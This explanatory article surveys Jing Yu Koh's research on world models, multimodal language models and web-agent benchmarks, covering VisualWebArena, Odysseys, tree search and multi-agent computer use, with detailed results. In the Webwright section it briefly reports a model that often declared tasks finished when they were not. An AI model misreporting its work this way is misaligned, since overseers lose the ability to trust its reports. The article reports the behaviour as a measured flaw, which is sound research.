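# Jing Yu Koh's research and views on web agents, their evaluation and their robustness

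## Who is Jing Yu Koh, and what did he build before web agents?

Jing Yu Koh is a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who builds and tests AI agents that operate websites and ordinary computer software by looking at the screen. Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024) released *VisualWebArena*, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) of web tasks that require looking at pictures. Koh also worked on *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of much longer browsing tasks, on methods that give an agent more computation, and on attacks against agents.

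An agent with control of a browser can spend money, send messages and change account settings without anyone watching each step. Whether anyone should let it do so depends partly on how often it finishes a job correctly and whether a stranger can redirect it by tampering with a picture on a page. Koh's papers report measurements of both. Nearly all of them have several authors, so their claims are not Koh's alone.

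Koh was at Google Research by May 2021 and still listed that affiliation on a paper in June 2022. By January 2023 he was publishing from Carnegie Mellon, where he did doctoral research with Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Daniel Fried. On his GitHub profile in June 2024, he described himself as a machine learning PhD student. In a June 2026 profile, he wrote that he had also led work on computer-use agents at TBD Lab, a research group at Meta. That month he was again first author of a paper with a Carnegie Mellon affiliation, *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026), which proposed splitting computer tasks among several agents.

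### How a web agent works

Suppose a user gives an agent a photograph of a lamp and asks it to buy the same lamp, or the closest match under $40, from an online shop.

The agent is built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Here the model receives the photograph, the written request and a screenshot of the shop's front page, and outputs a line of text naming an action, perhaps a click on the search box. Ordinary software carries out the click and takes a new screenshot, which goes back into the model. The agent is this whole loop, not just the model. A web agent acts through a browser, while a computer-use agent works the same way on any software with a screen, using clicks and keystrokes.

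The model needs to see as well as read because a product listing may not mention the shape of the shade or the colour of the base. *VisualWebArena* points out that most computer interfaces are designed for human perception, and that text-only models struggle to use the visual part.

A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. For the lamp, it might be twenty steps of searching, scrolling, opening and comparing four listings, filling in a form and paying. A benchmark contains hundreds of such tasks, and the success rate is the share that the agent completes in full. This measure is strict, so an agent that finds the right lamp but orders two of them fails and scores the same as one that never got past the front page.

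The agent never sees everything that matters, a condition called partial observability. Its screenshot shows the top of one page, while the delivery charge is further down, the basket is on another page and the login may have expired. Koh and colleagues list files, background processes, open tabs, login cookies and changing page content among the things a computer-use agent can see only in part. They add that the agent often cannot go back and look again. If it closed the tab with the better lamp and kept no note of it, that information may be gone.

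One remedy is to use more test-time compute, which is computation used while a trained model works on a task, rather than during training. In the lamp example, this could mean allowing the agent a hundred steps instead of twenty, or sending several agents to different shops at once. The model stays the same, but each task costs more and usually takes longer.

### Google Research: predicting rooms and drawing from text

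Koh's early work at Google dealt with partial observability in physical space. A robot in an unfamiliar building, for example, has to choose a direction before it can see what lies that way. Koh was first author of *Pathdreamer* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a world model for this situation. A world model predicts what an agent would observe if it took a given action. Given one or more 360-degree views from places the agent has already been, Pathdreamer generates views from places further along a proposed route, including rooms that no earlier view shows.

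It does this in two stages. The Structure Generator first produces a rough layout of the next view, consisting of a depth image, which records how far away each point is, and a segmentation image, which labels each point as wall, bed, door and so on. The Image Generator then turns that layout into a realistic colour picture. Both stages use a three-dimensional cloud of points built from the earlier views and projected into the new position, so that a wall the agent has already seen stays where it was.

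The point cloud contains no data about a room hidden around a corner, so the Structure Generator uses random noise to fill it in. During training it learns which variations are plausible. Each new sample of noise then produces a different layout, so the same doorway can lead to several different bedrooms. The team trained the system on 400,000 routes sampled from Matterport3D, a collection of 3D captures of 90 real buildings.

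The group used a navigation task to test whether the predictions were useful, since image quality alone would not show that. An agent receives written directions through a building it has never visited. At each point it lists many possible routes, a separate model scores how well the views along each route match the directions, and the agent takes the first step of the best route, then repeats the process. The group varied only the source of the views for the next one, two or three steps. The table gives the percentage of routes completed successfully.

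| Source of the views ahead | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current view, repeated | 35.7 | 36.8 | 40.6 |
| Blank images | 35.9 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Pathdreamer's predictions | 39.9 | 46.5 | 50.4 |
| Real views | 44.6 | 54.3 | 59.3 |

Pathdreamer's generated views thus gave the agent roughly half the benefit of real ones at every planning distance. However, the positions the agent could move to came from a ready-made map of the building, so Pathdreamer supplied the route's appearance but not its geometry.

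Image quality also fell with distance. The team measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are closer. In new buildings, starting from a single view, the score was 34.8 for the first step and 70.4 across one to six steps. When the researchers gave the second stage correct layouts instead of predicted ones, the score across one to six steps dropped to 39.9. So most of the decline came from wrong predictions of what the room contained, and comparatively little from poor rendering.

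Koh had co-authored an earlier method for long-term video prediction that also worked in two stages, and the Pathdreamer team tried its network on their data. The network often labelled an entire view as one kind of object. The team blamed the large jumps between viewpoints, about two metres on average, and used the point cloud instead.

A year later, Koh was part of a much larger project that didn't involve navigation. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presented Parti, a system that generates images from written descriptions. Parti treats this as a kind of translation from text into visual "words". First, a tokenizer, a network that converts images into discrete codes, learns a vocabulary of 8,192 visual words and represents each 256-by-256-pixel image as a sequence of 1,024 of them. Then a second network reads the description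 and predicts the visual words one after another, much as a language model predicts text. The tokenizer's decoder turns the sequence back into pixels, and another module enlarges the image.

This approach was attractive because methods for scaling up language models applied almost unchanged. The team trained four versions, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and found that quality rose consistently with size. On MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the largest version reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 7.23 without training on that set, a record at the time. It could also follow long prompts. One was a 67-word description of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* that named neither the painting nor the painter.

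Koh is third of seventeen authors on the Parti paper. The author list marks Jiahui Yu and Yonghui Wu as equal contributors and Koh as one of eight people who made a "core contribution", so he contributed substantially to Parti but did not lead it. The project also produced PartiPrompts, a collection of more than 1,600 test descriptions sorted by subject and type of difficulty, which Koh used again later at Carnegie Mellon.

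### Carnegie Mellon: connecting language models to pictures

Parti needed 20 billion parameters trained for one purpose. The systems in Koh's first doctoral papers took far less computation to train because they used existing large models and trained only the connections between them. In January 2023, *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2023) introduced FROMAGe, a system that accepts text and images in any order and replies with both. It picks the images in its replies from an existing collection rather than generating them.

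Two large components stay frozen, meaning their parameters don't change during training. One is OPT, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that had only handled text. The other is the image half of CLIP, which turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. The researchers train only three linear mappings, each a single matrix multiplication, and the embedding of one new token, for a total of about 5.5 million parameters.

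The first mapping, for image input, converts CLIP's embedding of an image into the kind of vector OPT normally receives for a word, so the image can appear in the text like a word. To train this mapping, the researchers put the converted image before its caption and adjust the mapping so that OPT predicts the caption's words as accurately as possible.

The system uses the new token, a retrieval marker added to OPT's vocabulary, to output pictures. During training, the marker comes at the end of every caption. OPT reads from left to right, so its internal state at any word reflects only that word and the ones before it. The marker adds one more step of processing over the whole caption, and OPT's state at that step serves as a summary. The second mapping converts this summary into a list of 256 numbers, and the third converts CLIP's image embeddings into lists of the same length, so captions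 and pictures can be compared directly. When the finished system writes the marker in a reply, it finds the picture whose list is closest to the marker's and inserts it there.

For that to work, a caption and its own picture have to end up close together and everything else further apart. This is the job of a contrastive loss, the quantity that training drives down. For a batch of $N$ captions $x_i$ with their pictures $y_i$, it is

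$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x_i,y_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x_i,y_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers, which depends on the angle between them and not on their length, and $\tau$ is a learned constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from exact ones. The fraction compares a caption's similarity to its own picture with its similarity to all the pictures in the batch. It approaches one, and the loss approaches zero, only when the caption is much more similar to its own picture than to the others. In a batch of 180, each caption is compared with 179 wrong pictures. A second loss does the same from picture to caption, and the total adds both to the captioning objective.

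Training took one day on one graphics processor, while Flamingo, a leading vision-language model of the time, had needed 1,535 of Google's AI chips for 15 days. Flamingo was still much better at answering questions about an image, but it could not output images.

The main test used illustrated stories of five pictures, each with a line of text. The system saw all five lines and the first four pictures and had to find the fifth picture. FROMAGe ranked the right one first in 18.2% of cases. CLIP managed 8.8% when it had the five lines alone, and only 2.4% when the researchers averaged in the pictures too. Given nothing but the last line, CLIP did slightly better than FROMAGe, 11.9% against 11.3%. The advantage therefore lay in using a longer context, and pictures were a large part of it: adding the four earlier images raised FROMAGe's own score from 13.2% to 18.2%. (Koh and colleagues also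 report a 61% gain from one line to the full story, but that comparison flatters the system somewhat, since only the full-story test removed the pictures already shown from the candidates.)

Keeping the language model frozen improved results as well as reducing training costs. When the researchers trained OPT as well, the story score in a comparable run dropped from 12.8% to 6.2%, and accuracy at choosing the right answer in a conversation about an image dropped from 14.6% to 1.0%. They think the extra training damaged abilities OPT had learned from text, such as adapting to examples in its input.

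FROMAGe's makers acknowledged two weaknesses. The model often kept writing text where a picture would have been better, so they had to raise the marker's probability artificially to get good demonstrations. It could also only show images from its collection, so the fantastical requests people enjoy giving image generators tended to bring back irrelevant photographs.

Four months later, Koh, Fried and Salakhutdinov (2023) addressed the second weakness in *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models*. Their system, GILL, keeps the retrieval method and adds a third frozen component, the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion normally uses its own text encoder, which turns a prompt into 77 vectors. GILL has to produce 77 vectors of the same kind from the internal states of OPT, a model built separately for a different purpose.

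A linear mapping, enough for retrieval, could not cope with complicated prompts. The group replaced the single marker with eight image tokens, to carry more detail, and trained a small four-layer network called GILLMapper to do the conversion. The training target is simple. For a caption $y$, GILLMapper's output should match what Stable Diffusion's encoder $T$ produces for the same caption:

$$l_g(y) = \left\| f(h_1,\dots,h_8,\,q_1,\dots,q_{77}) - T(y) \right\|^2$$

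The $h$ terms are OPT's states at the eight image tokens. The $q$ terms are learned queries, one for each vector that Stable Diffusion expects. Because the target is the encoder's output, not a finished picture, the researchers could compute the targets in advance and didn't have to run the image generator during training. The system has about 50 million trainable parameters and roughly 8 billion frozen ones. Training took two days on two GPUs.

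Koh and colleagues compared GILL with Stable Diffusion on illustrated stories and on conversations about a picture, scoring each generated image by its similarity to the real one. GILL did better when the text was long, as in dialogue, and improved further when the input included images, which Stable Diffusion by itself cannot take. This may seem slightly odd, because GILLMapper was trained to imitate Stable Diffusion's own text encoder. Koh and colleagues attribute the result to GILL's language model, which makes better use of long text than the encoder does. The scores measure whether an image fits its context and are a weak measure of how good it looks.

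The system still had to choose between retrieving an image and generating one. Retrieval works better for a common animal, but generation works better if the animal should be wearing a spacesuit. To train the system to choose, the researchers used PartiPrompts again. For each of 1,632 descriptions, they generated one image with Stable Diffusion and retrieved one from a large photo collection, and five people picked the better match. They kept the roughly 900 cases in which at least four of the five agreed, and used 600 of them to train a linear classifier that selects retrieval or generation based on OPT's states at the image tokens. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are "somewhat model dependent". With a stronger image generator, people would presumably have preferred the generated image more often, and the classifier would need new labels.

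## How well do AI agents carry out tasks on the web?

By the end of 2023, Koh had built models that could process text and images together. VisualWebArena, released in January 2024, tested whether such models could use visual information to complete tasks on websites. Odysseys, released in April 2026, used much longer tasks and scored them differently.

### VisualWebArena

Koh and colleagues wrote 910 tasks for three websites: a classifieds site with 65,955 listings, an online shop with product data from Amazon, and a Reddit-like forum with 31,464 posts. The shop and the forum came from WebArena, an earlier benchmark whose tasks did not require vision. Research groups run their own copies of the sites, so agents can place orders and publish posts without affecting anyone, and every group tests on the same pages.

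Each task depends on something visible, such as a colour that the written listing leaves out. About a quarter of the tasks also include pictures in the request. Six graduate students, all co-authors, wrote templates with blanks for details such as the item and the price range, then filled in the blanks to make several tasks from each template. They made 46 tasks impossible on purpose, to test whether an agent would stop and explain why.

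At each step, the agent receives the addresses of the open tabs and the content of the active tab. It chooses one of twelve actions: click, hover, type, press a key combination, scroll, open a tab, switch tabs, close a tab, go to an address, go back, go forward, or stop and give an answer. When it stops, a program written for that task returns a score of 1 or 0.

One shopping task gives the agent a picture of a man in a green polo shirt and the instruction "Add something like what the man is wearing to my wish list". In a successful run, the agent might search for "green polo shirt", compare the product photographs, open a suitable one, click the wish-list button and stop. The checking program then opens the wish-list page, finds the product image and asks BLIP-2, a small vision-language model, whether it shows a polo shirt and whether the shirt is green. The agent scores 1 if both answers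 are yes.

The program uses questions because too many shirts would be acceptable to list them all. The check is stricter when only one answer is right. For a request to buy the cheapest red blanket, the program opens the latest order and looks for a particular product code and the word "Red". Other programs compare the agent's written answer with the correct one, or an uploaded picture with the original.

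These checks are precise but incomplete. The polo-shirt program checks only the wish list, so an agent that also ordered three pairs of shoes would still score 1.

### Set-of-marks prompting

A web agent has to click on an item after finding it, but few models in early 2024 had been trained to point to exact positions on a screen. Koh and colleagues adapted set-of-marks prompting, which Jianwei Yang and others had introduced in 2023. Before each step, a script draws a numbered box around every element the agent can use. The model receives the labelled screenshot and a text list of the same elements, and replies with an action and a number, such as "click 27".

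The alternative was the accessibility tree, a simplified text outline of a page that browsers produce for tools such as screen readers. Replacing the tree with numbered boxes raised the success rate of GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, from 12.4% to 17.1% on the forum and from 8.1% to 9.8% on the classifieds site, but lowered it from 19.7% to 19.3% in the shop. The researchers attribute the gains to pages with many small, closely packed pictures, which are hard to tell apart in a text outline. Google's Gemini-Pro did slightly worse with the boxes, so the technique only helped a model that could already read the labels reliably.

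### The 2024 scores

| Agent | What it received | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Accessibility tree | 7.25 |
| GPT-4 | Tree with image captions | 12.75 |
| GPT-4V | Tree, captions and screenshot | 15.05 |
| GPT-4V | Captions and screenshot with set-of-marks | 16.37 |
| GPT-4o | Captions and screenshot with set-of-marks | 19.78 |
| College students | The web page | 88.70 |

The captions, which a separate model wrote, account for more than half of the improvement from 7.25% to 16.37%, so a rough description of each picture was often enough. Seeing the page mattered more on the visually hardest tasks, where GPT-4V with set-of-marks reached 12.4%, compared with 8.0% for GPT-4 with captions.

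The human figure comes from seven students who attempted 230 of the tasks. Some had helped write the benchmark, but none attempted a task they had written. Their mistakes were mostly small, such as putting an item in the shopping cart instead of on the wish list. Some also gave up on long searches after five or ten minutes, and Koh and colleagues expected strong agents to do better than people on such tasks.

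Poor vision can't explain most of the agents' failures. Even on visually easy tasks that needed three actions or fewer, GPT-4V with set-of-marks succeeded only 30.1% of the time. Asked to buy an item with a banana theme, it put the right one in the cart and started to check out, but then rejected the item in its written reasoning and stopped. It abandoned an order for chocolate bars because the "add to cart" button was just below the visible part of the page. Another GPT-4V agent, comparing two makeup palettes, spent most of its steps switching between their tabs. An agent asked to add a country code to a phone number kept typing the new number after the old one, instead of replacing it, until it ran out of steps. Koh and colleagues thought a better record of past actions would reduce such looping.

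### Later scores and criticism

These numbers are out of date. Koh's later work on tree search improved on them, and the models in the table are several generations old. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro* that VisualWebArena does not reset its sites between tasks, so anything an agent changes during one task can affect the next. For example, if an earlier run left a green polo shirt on the wish list, the check described above might give the wrong result.

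They also object that benchmarks of this type produce many tasks from few templates, so the tasks are less varied than one would expect from their number. They count 233 templates in VisualWebArena, while Koh and colleagues report 314. The lower count fits better with the human test, which had 230 tasks, one per template.

WebArena-Pro has 300 tasks, each with its own template, on 20 self-hosted applications that reset to their starting state before every task. OpenAI's Codex running GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the best success rate, 62.3%. This is a recent result from a benchmark in the same family as VisualWebArena, not from VisualWebArena itself. The 62.3% rate probably understates how well agents do on ordinary tasks, because the team discarded any task that a test agent solved on its first attempt.

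The software around the model made a large difference. Agents using an accessibility tree and set-of-marks screenshots, much like Koh's in 2024, scored at most 30.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro powered one of the two agents that tied at that score, but it scored 48.0% inside OpenCode, a coding agent with browser tools. Kerboua and colleagues caution that the agents in such comparisons differ in several ways at once, including the tools available and the amount of computation.

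### Why Koh's group moved to longer tasks

GPT-4V with set-of-marks averaged fewer than ten steps per VisualWebArena task. In *Odysseys* (2026), Lawrence Jang, Koh and colleagues argue that short tasks on a single site no longer distinguish between the best models, and that real browsing spans many sites and sometimes takes hours. Jang and Koh are equal first authors.

There is good evidence for this on Online-Mind2Web, a popular set of 300 tasks on real websites, such as finding full-time legal jobs in San Diego above a certain salary. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller reports a 97% success rate for an agent from Browser Use, the company he runs. The claim is weaker for short tasks in general, since the best agent failed about a third of the single-site tasks in WebArena-Pro.

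For Odysseys, researchers recruited 248 people in the United States and Britain, who used a program that divided their Chrome history into "journeys", each a group of page visits belonging to one activity. The participants labelled each of 2,380 journeys with the request they would have given an AI tool. A language model then compared the labels with the pages and rated 71.8% of the labels inaccurate, such as "find a good laptop" for a history that showed a single product page. The model proposed better labels, the researchers checked the journeys by hand, and 696 journeys remained.

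Most of these journeys were short visits to one site, so the team combined them. Software grouped journeys with similar labels, linked groups on related themes and drew 12 to 24 candidates from neighbouring groups. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, picked several that could form one errand, put them in order and wrote the request. This process produced 90 tasks, and the researchers wrote another 30 based on their own needs.

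The remaining 80, all hard, came from expanding single journeys. A price check at one New York bagel shop, for instance, could become a comparison of several popular shops. GPT-5.4 produced 567 usable candidates, and the researchers chose 80 after reviewing the strongest. (An early draft of the paper had only 120 tasks and a top score of 53%, which the 200-task version replaced.)

GPT-5.4 helped to write 170 of the 200 tasks, and some of them combine unrelated subjects oddly. One moves from the cost of leasing a Tesla in Los Angeles to trailers under $10,000 that a person could live in. The requests average 272 words, far more than most people would type, partly because they include instructions to leave pages open as evidence. Helping to write the tasks could have given GPT-5.4 an advantage when it was tested on them, but it fully completed only 3.7% of the hard ones.

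Odysseys excludes journeys that need a login, and its tasks are designed to avoid purchases and form submissions, because the agents work on live websites. This limit is more important for anyone thinking of giving an agent a credit card. A high score on Odysseys is therefore little evidence of whether an agent can be trusted with an account. Researchers can at least test this in VisualWebArena's sandbox.

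### Grading one requirement at a time

Writing a checking program for every Odysseys task would have been impractical. Online-Mind2Web instead has a language model review the whole trajectory and return a single pass or fail, but Jang and colleagues found this unreliable for long runs. They divided each task into a rubric of 3 to 12 requirements, averaging 6.1. They check each requirement with a separate call to a small Gemini model, which receives all the screenshots and actions and returns success or failure.

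Their example is a trip from Pittsburgh to a wedding in Palm Springs. As Jang and colleagues set it out, the rubric has eight requirements:

- search for non-stop flights to Los Angeles and open the best one
- search for flights to Palm Springs and open the best one
- check the drive from Los Angeles against a window from 9am to 4pm
- compare the two airports and recommend one
- find a rental car with its type and rate
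- work out whether detours to two places, Soban and Holbox, are feasible
- write a day-by-day itinerary in CryptPad, an online document editor
- give a final summary

The agent met seven of the eight. If task $i$ has $K_i$ requirements, and $r_{ik}$ is 1 when the agent meets requirement $k$ and 0 otherwise, its rubric score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i} r_{ik}$$

Here that is 7/8, or about 88%. The success rate counts only tasks with $s_i = 1$ as successes, so this run does not count as one.

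The score depends on how well the list covers the request. The Palm Springs request also includes booking a hotel if needed, but none of the eight requirements mentions a hotel, at least in their shortened form.

To test the automatic grader, people marked the requirements in 120 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

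$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.788 for individual requirements and 0.849 for whole tasks. The Online-Mind2Web judge, with its single verdict, reached 0.508 and missed about 30% of the runs that people counted as successes. The rubric grader missed 3%, though about one in ten of the tasks it passed were failures according to the human markers.

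This is strong evidence that the grader applies a rubric much as a person would. It is weaker evidence that rubrics are the better measure of success, because the people marked the same requirements that the rubric grader received, while the single-verdict judge had no such list. All the marked runs also came from one model. The figure of 120 matches the early draft, which suggests that the check did not include the 80 hard tasks added later.

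Other researchers have adopted the method. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, uses the same grading procedure but gives some requirements more weight than others. WebArena-Pro also uses rubrics, but where possible it first checks the application's stored data and uses a language model only if that check is inconclusive. This seems the safer design, although it doesn't work on live websites that the researchers don't control.

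### What the agents achieved on Odysseys

Each agent had up to 100 steps per task. The table shows the main results.

| Model | Average rubric score (%) | Success rate (%) | Average steps | Rubric score per step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9 | 44.5 | 81.3 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4 | 33.5 | 64.4 | 1.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8 | 31.0 | 80.4 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.4 | 10.5 | 41.7 | 1.12 |
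| Qwen-3.5-9B | 42.6 | 13.5 | 78.3 | 0.75 |

Opus 4.6's success rate fell steeply with task difficulty, from 97.8% on easy tasks to 71.7% on medium ones and 11.0% on hard ones. Hard tasks make up more than half of the benchmark.

The last column reflects a view that Koh and his co-authors state firmly: efficiency is "a first-class concern" alongside success. A run of 100 steps took Opus 4.6 about half an hour and cost about $2.50, and Jang and colleagues consider that far longer than a person would wait. Their measure, Trajectory Efficiency, divides each task's rubric score by the number of steps $n_i$ and averages the result over all $N$ tasks:

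$$\text{Trajectory Efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{n_i}$$

At the best rate, 1.15% per step, a full score would take about 87 steps. GPT-5.4-mini has the second-best rate but completes only one task in ten, so the measure needs to be read alongside the success rate. The rate also depends on what counts as a step. GPT-5.4 often sent several actions in one step, averaging about two, while Opus 4.6 always sent one and waited for a new screenshot.

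The two leading models failed in different ways. Opus 4.6 tended to keep collecting information until it ran out of steps, without starting the document the user had requested. This happened in six of the twelve runs in which it met no requirements. GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote a long, correct plan but then ended the run after a few steps, or before using the browser. Both models did badly on tasks with many parallel parts. When asked to plan a visit to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with travel, hotels and food, they got stuck on early stages such as collecting the schedules. Jang and colleagues suggest dividing such work among several agents, an idea Koh later tested.

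The step limit also held Opus 4.6 back substantially. Raising it to 200 increased the success rate to 76.5%, and the rubric score per step hardly changed, so the extra steps were about as productive as the earlier ones. This result fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that performance levels off with more steps. For Opus 4.6, 44.5% is better read as the share of tasks it could finish in about half an hour.

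More steps did not help every model. On 76 of the hard tasks, Opus 4.6's success rate rose from about 10% at 100 steps to 64.5% at 200, while Qwen-3.5-9B, a much smaller model, had completed one task by step 100 and no more by step 200. Opus 4.6 also still failed some tasks with 200 steps. While planning a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel prices for every weekend in May and never wrote the plan. The researchers estimate that even if every run that hit the 200-step limit had eventually succeeded, Opus 4.6's success rate would have reached only 86%.

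Changing how the model controls the browser brought a similar improvement without a higher step limit. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a terminal, where it wrote programs to operate the browser instead of choosing clicks from screenshots. Its success rate on Odysseys rose from 33.5% to 60.1%, still within 100 steps. However, one step can contain a script that performs many browser actions, so the step counts aren't directly comparable. The model also often declared a task finished when it wasn't, so the team made it rerun its final script and pass a check of its own work before it could stop.

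Comparing Odysseys scores over time will get harder. Kerboua and colleagues note that pages, layouts and site policies on the live web change between runs, so two agents tested months apart don't face quite the same tasks. The grader also records a failure when a website blocks the agent from meeting a requirement. If a site tightened its defences against bots, an agent's score could fall even if the agent hadn't changed.

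## Do search and teams of agents make computer use more reliable?

A higher step limit lets an agent go further along its chosen path, which doesn't help much if the path is wrong. Koh was first author of two papers that instead use extra computation to try several paths. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024; journal version September 2025), one agent tests different actions and returns to an earlier page when the results look poor. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* divides the paths among different agents.

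### How tree search works

An ordinary agent picks one action at a time and has to live with the result. If its fourth click leads to the wrong page, every later decision starts from there. Tree search tries actions out on the website itself and keeps a list, called the frontier, of states to visit next. A state here means the website after a particular sequence of actions. The search repeats four steps:

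1. Take the state with the highest score from the frontier and go to it.
2. Score that state with a value function, which estimates how promising it is for reaching the goal.
3. If the score passes a set threshold, or the search has scored 20 states, stop and go to the best state found.
4. Otherwise, ask the model for five possible next actions and add the resulting states to the frontier.

The agent starts a new search from the best state. Koh and colleagues allowed at most five actions in the final path, mainly to save money. They chose the five candidates in step 4 by sampling 20 replies from the model and keeping the most frequent actions.

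The value function is a separate set of calls to a vision-language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments. It receives the user's request, recent screenshots, the actions so far and the page address. The model says whether the task is complete and, if not, whether the agent is on the right track. Success counts as 1, being on the right track as 0.5, and anything else as 0. Because a single answer is unreliable, the researchers collect 20 answers $r_j$ and average them:

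$$v = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} r_j$$

Suppose the agent has to find the shop page for the lamp in a user's photograph. The scores below are invented, and the model proposes two actions per state instead of five.

| Visit | State | Success / on track / failing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Front page | 0 / 8 / 12 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Lighting category | 0 / 10 / 10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | First listing in the category | 0 / 2 / 18 | 0.05 |
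| 4 | Category sorted by price | 0 / 4 / 16 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Search results for "brass lamp" | 0 / 16 / 4 | 0.40 |
| 6 | First listing in the results | 20 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 |

From the front page, the model proposes opening the lighting category or searching for "brass lamp". Both resulting states join the frontier with the front page's score of 0.20, because a new state keeps its parent's score until the agent visits it. The agent tries the category first and explores two pages from there, but one shows the wrong lamp and the other begins with light bulbs. The untried search, still at 0.20, is now the best state on the frontier, so the agent backtracks. The search results look better, and the first listing is the right lamp.

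To backtrack, the software resets the website and replays the actions that lead to the chosen state. The browser's back button would be quicker, but it can lose the scroll position and any text already typed.

### What search gained

Koh and colleagues emphasise relative gains, which can look large when the starting score is low. The table also gives the difference in percentage points.

| Benchmark and model | Without search (%) | With search (%) | Gain in points | Relative gain (%) |
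|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, GPT-4o | 18.9 | 26.4 | 7.5 | 40 |
| VisualWebArena, Llama-3-70B | 7.6 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 120 |
| WebArena, GPT-4o | 15.0 | 19.2 | 4.2 | 28 |
| WebArena, Llama-3-70B | 7.6 | 10.1 | 2.5 | 32 |

GPT-4o's VisualWebArena result was a record at the time and beat the 19.8% that the same model scored without search when it could take 30 actions instead of five. On WebArena, however, other agents scored much higher. The best in the paper's comparison reached 45.7%, and several of the leaders relied on site-specific guidelines or a better way of presenting pages to the model. Koh and colleagues think search could be added to such agents, but left that for later work.

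They used 200 VisualWebArena tasks to find out which parts of the method mattered. Without search, GPT-4o completed 24.5% of these. Scoring up to five states per search raised this to 32.0%, and scoring up to 20 raised it to 37.0%, so the first five states accounted for more than half of the improvement. Looking further ahead also helped. With five candidate actions and the full budget of 20 states, the success rate rose from 32.0% when the search looked one action ahead to 37.0% when it looked five ahead.

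The quality of the scores made a similar difference. With one GPT-4o judgement per state instead of 20, the success rate was 28.5%, slightly below the 30.0% from averaging 20 judgements by LLaVA, a weaker open model. When the researchers replaced the value function with the benchmark's checking program, the rate rose to 43.5%. The checker gives no credit for partial progress, so 43.5% isn't a strict upper limit. Still, more than half of the tasks failed even though the checker detects every correct result, which suggests that the agent often didn't reach one within five actions.

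### Slow runs and irreversible actions

A search that scores 20 states can need up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent that acts without searching, and resetting the site and replaying actions adds time.

A more serious problem is that the search has to carry out an action to see where it leads. This is harmless in the sandbox, but on a real shopping site, an agent that tries the "place order" button places a real order, and going back to an earlier page doesn't cancel it. Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognise such actions and block them during the search. They also suggest simulating the results of actions with a world model, as Pathdreamer did for rooms.

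Replaying actions also assumes that the website responds the same way each time, which is reasonable for a private copy but less so for a live site.

### From one agent to a team

In *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, Koh and colleagues moved from single actions to whole subtasks. A manager model turns the request into a directed acyclic graph, a set of subtasks joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each arrow points from a subtask to one that needs its result. The software starts every subtask whose prerequisites are complete, with up to four agents working at once, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer).

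When an agent finishes, the manager receives its report and latest screenshots. It can then add or remove subtasks, rewrite instructions, or cancel a running agent. It can make up to ten such revisions. The manager also decides which new files to keep and pass on, and a later agent can take over an earlier one's machine with its tabs still open. Koh and colleagues designed these features to cope with partial observability.

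One Odysseys task involved flights from London to Seoul and reviews of two hotels. The manager started the flight search and both hotel searches at the same time. When Booking.com returned nothing for "The Joseon Hotel Seoul", the manager created a new subtask with other spellings, including "Josun Palace". It also added a second flight search on Skyscanner. The final answer combined the hotel reviews with the flight results the agents had managed to collect.

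All the agents in Koh's design run the same model and differ only in their instructions. Other teams of agents include specialists. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system that can write and run code as well as click through the screen. Koh's design is simpler, and a new model can replace the old one without changes to the rest of the system.

### Results and run times

The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, for the agents and Claude Opus 4.6 for the manager. Besides Odysseys and Online-Mind2Web, the researchers tested on OSWorld, which has 369 desktop tasks such as editing documents, and WebTailBench-v2, which has 609 varied web tasks. Times are medians per task.

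| Benchmark | One agent (%) | Team, Opus manager (%) | Team, Qwen manager (%) | One agent (min) | Team, Opus manager (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.8 | 48.5 | 44.9 | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2 | 55.6 | 52.4 | 18.5 | 33.6 |
| WebTailBench-v2 | 20.8 | 29.5 | 23.8 | 39.0 | 55.2 |
| Odysseys | 8.5 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 162.4 | 110.3 |

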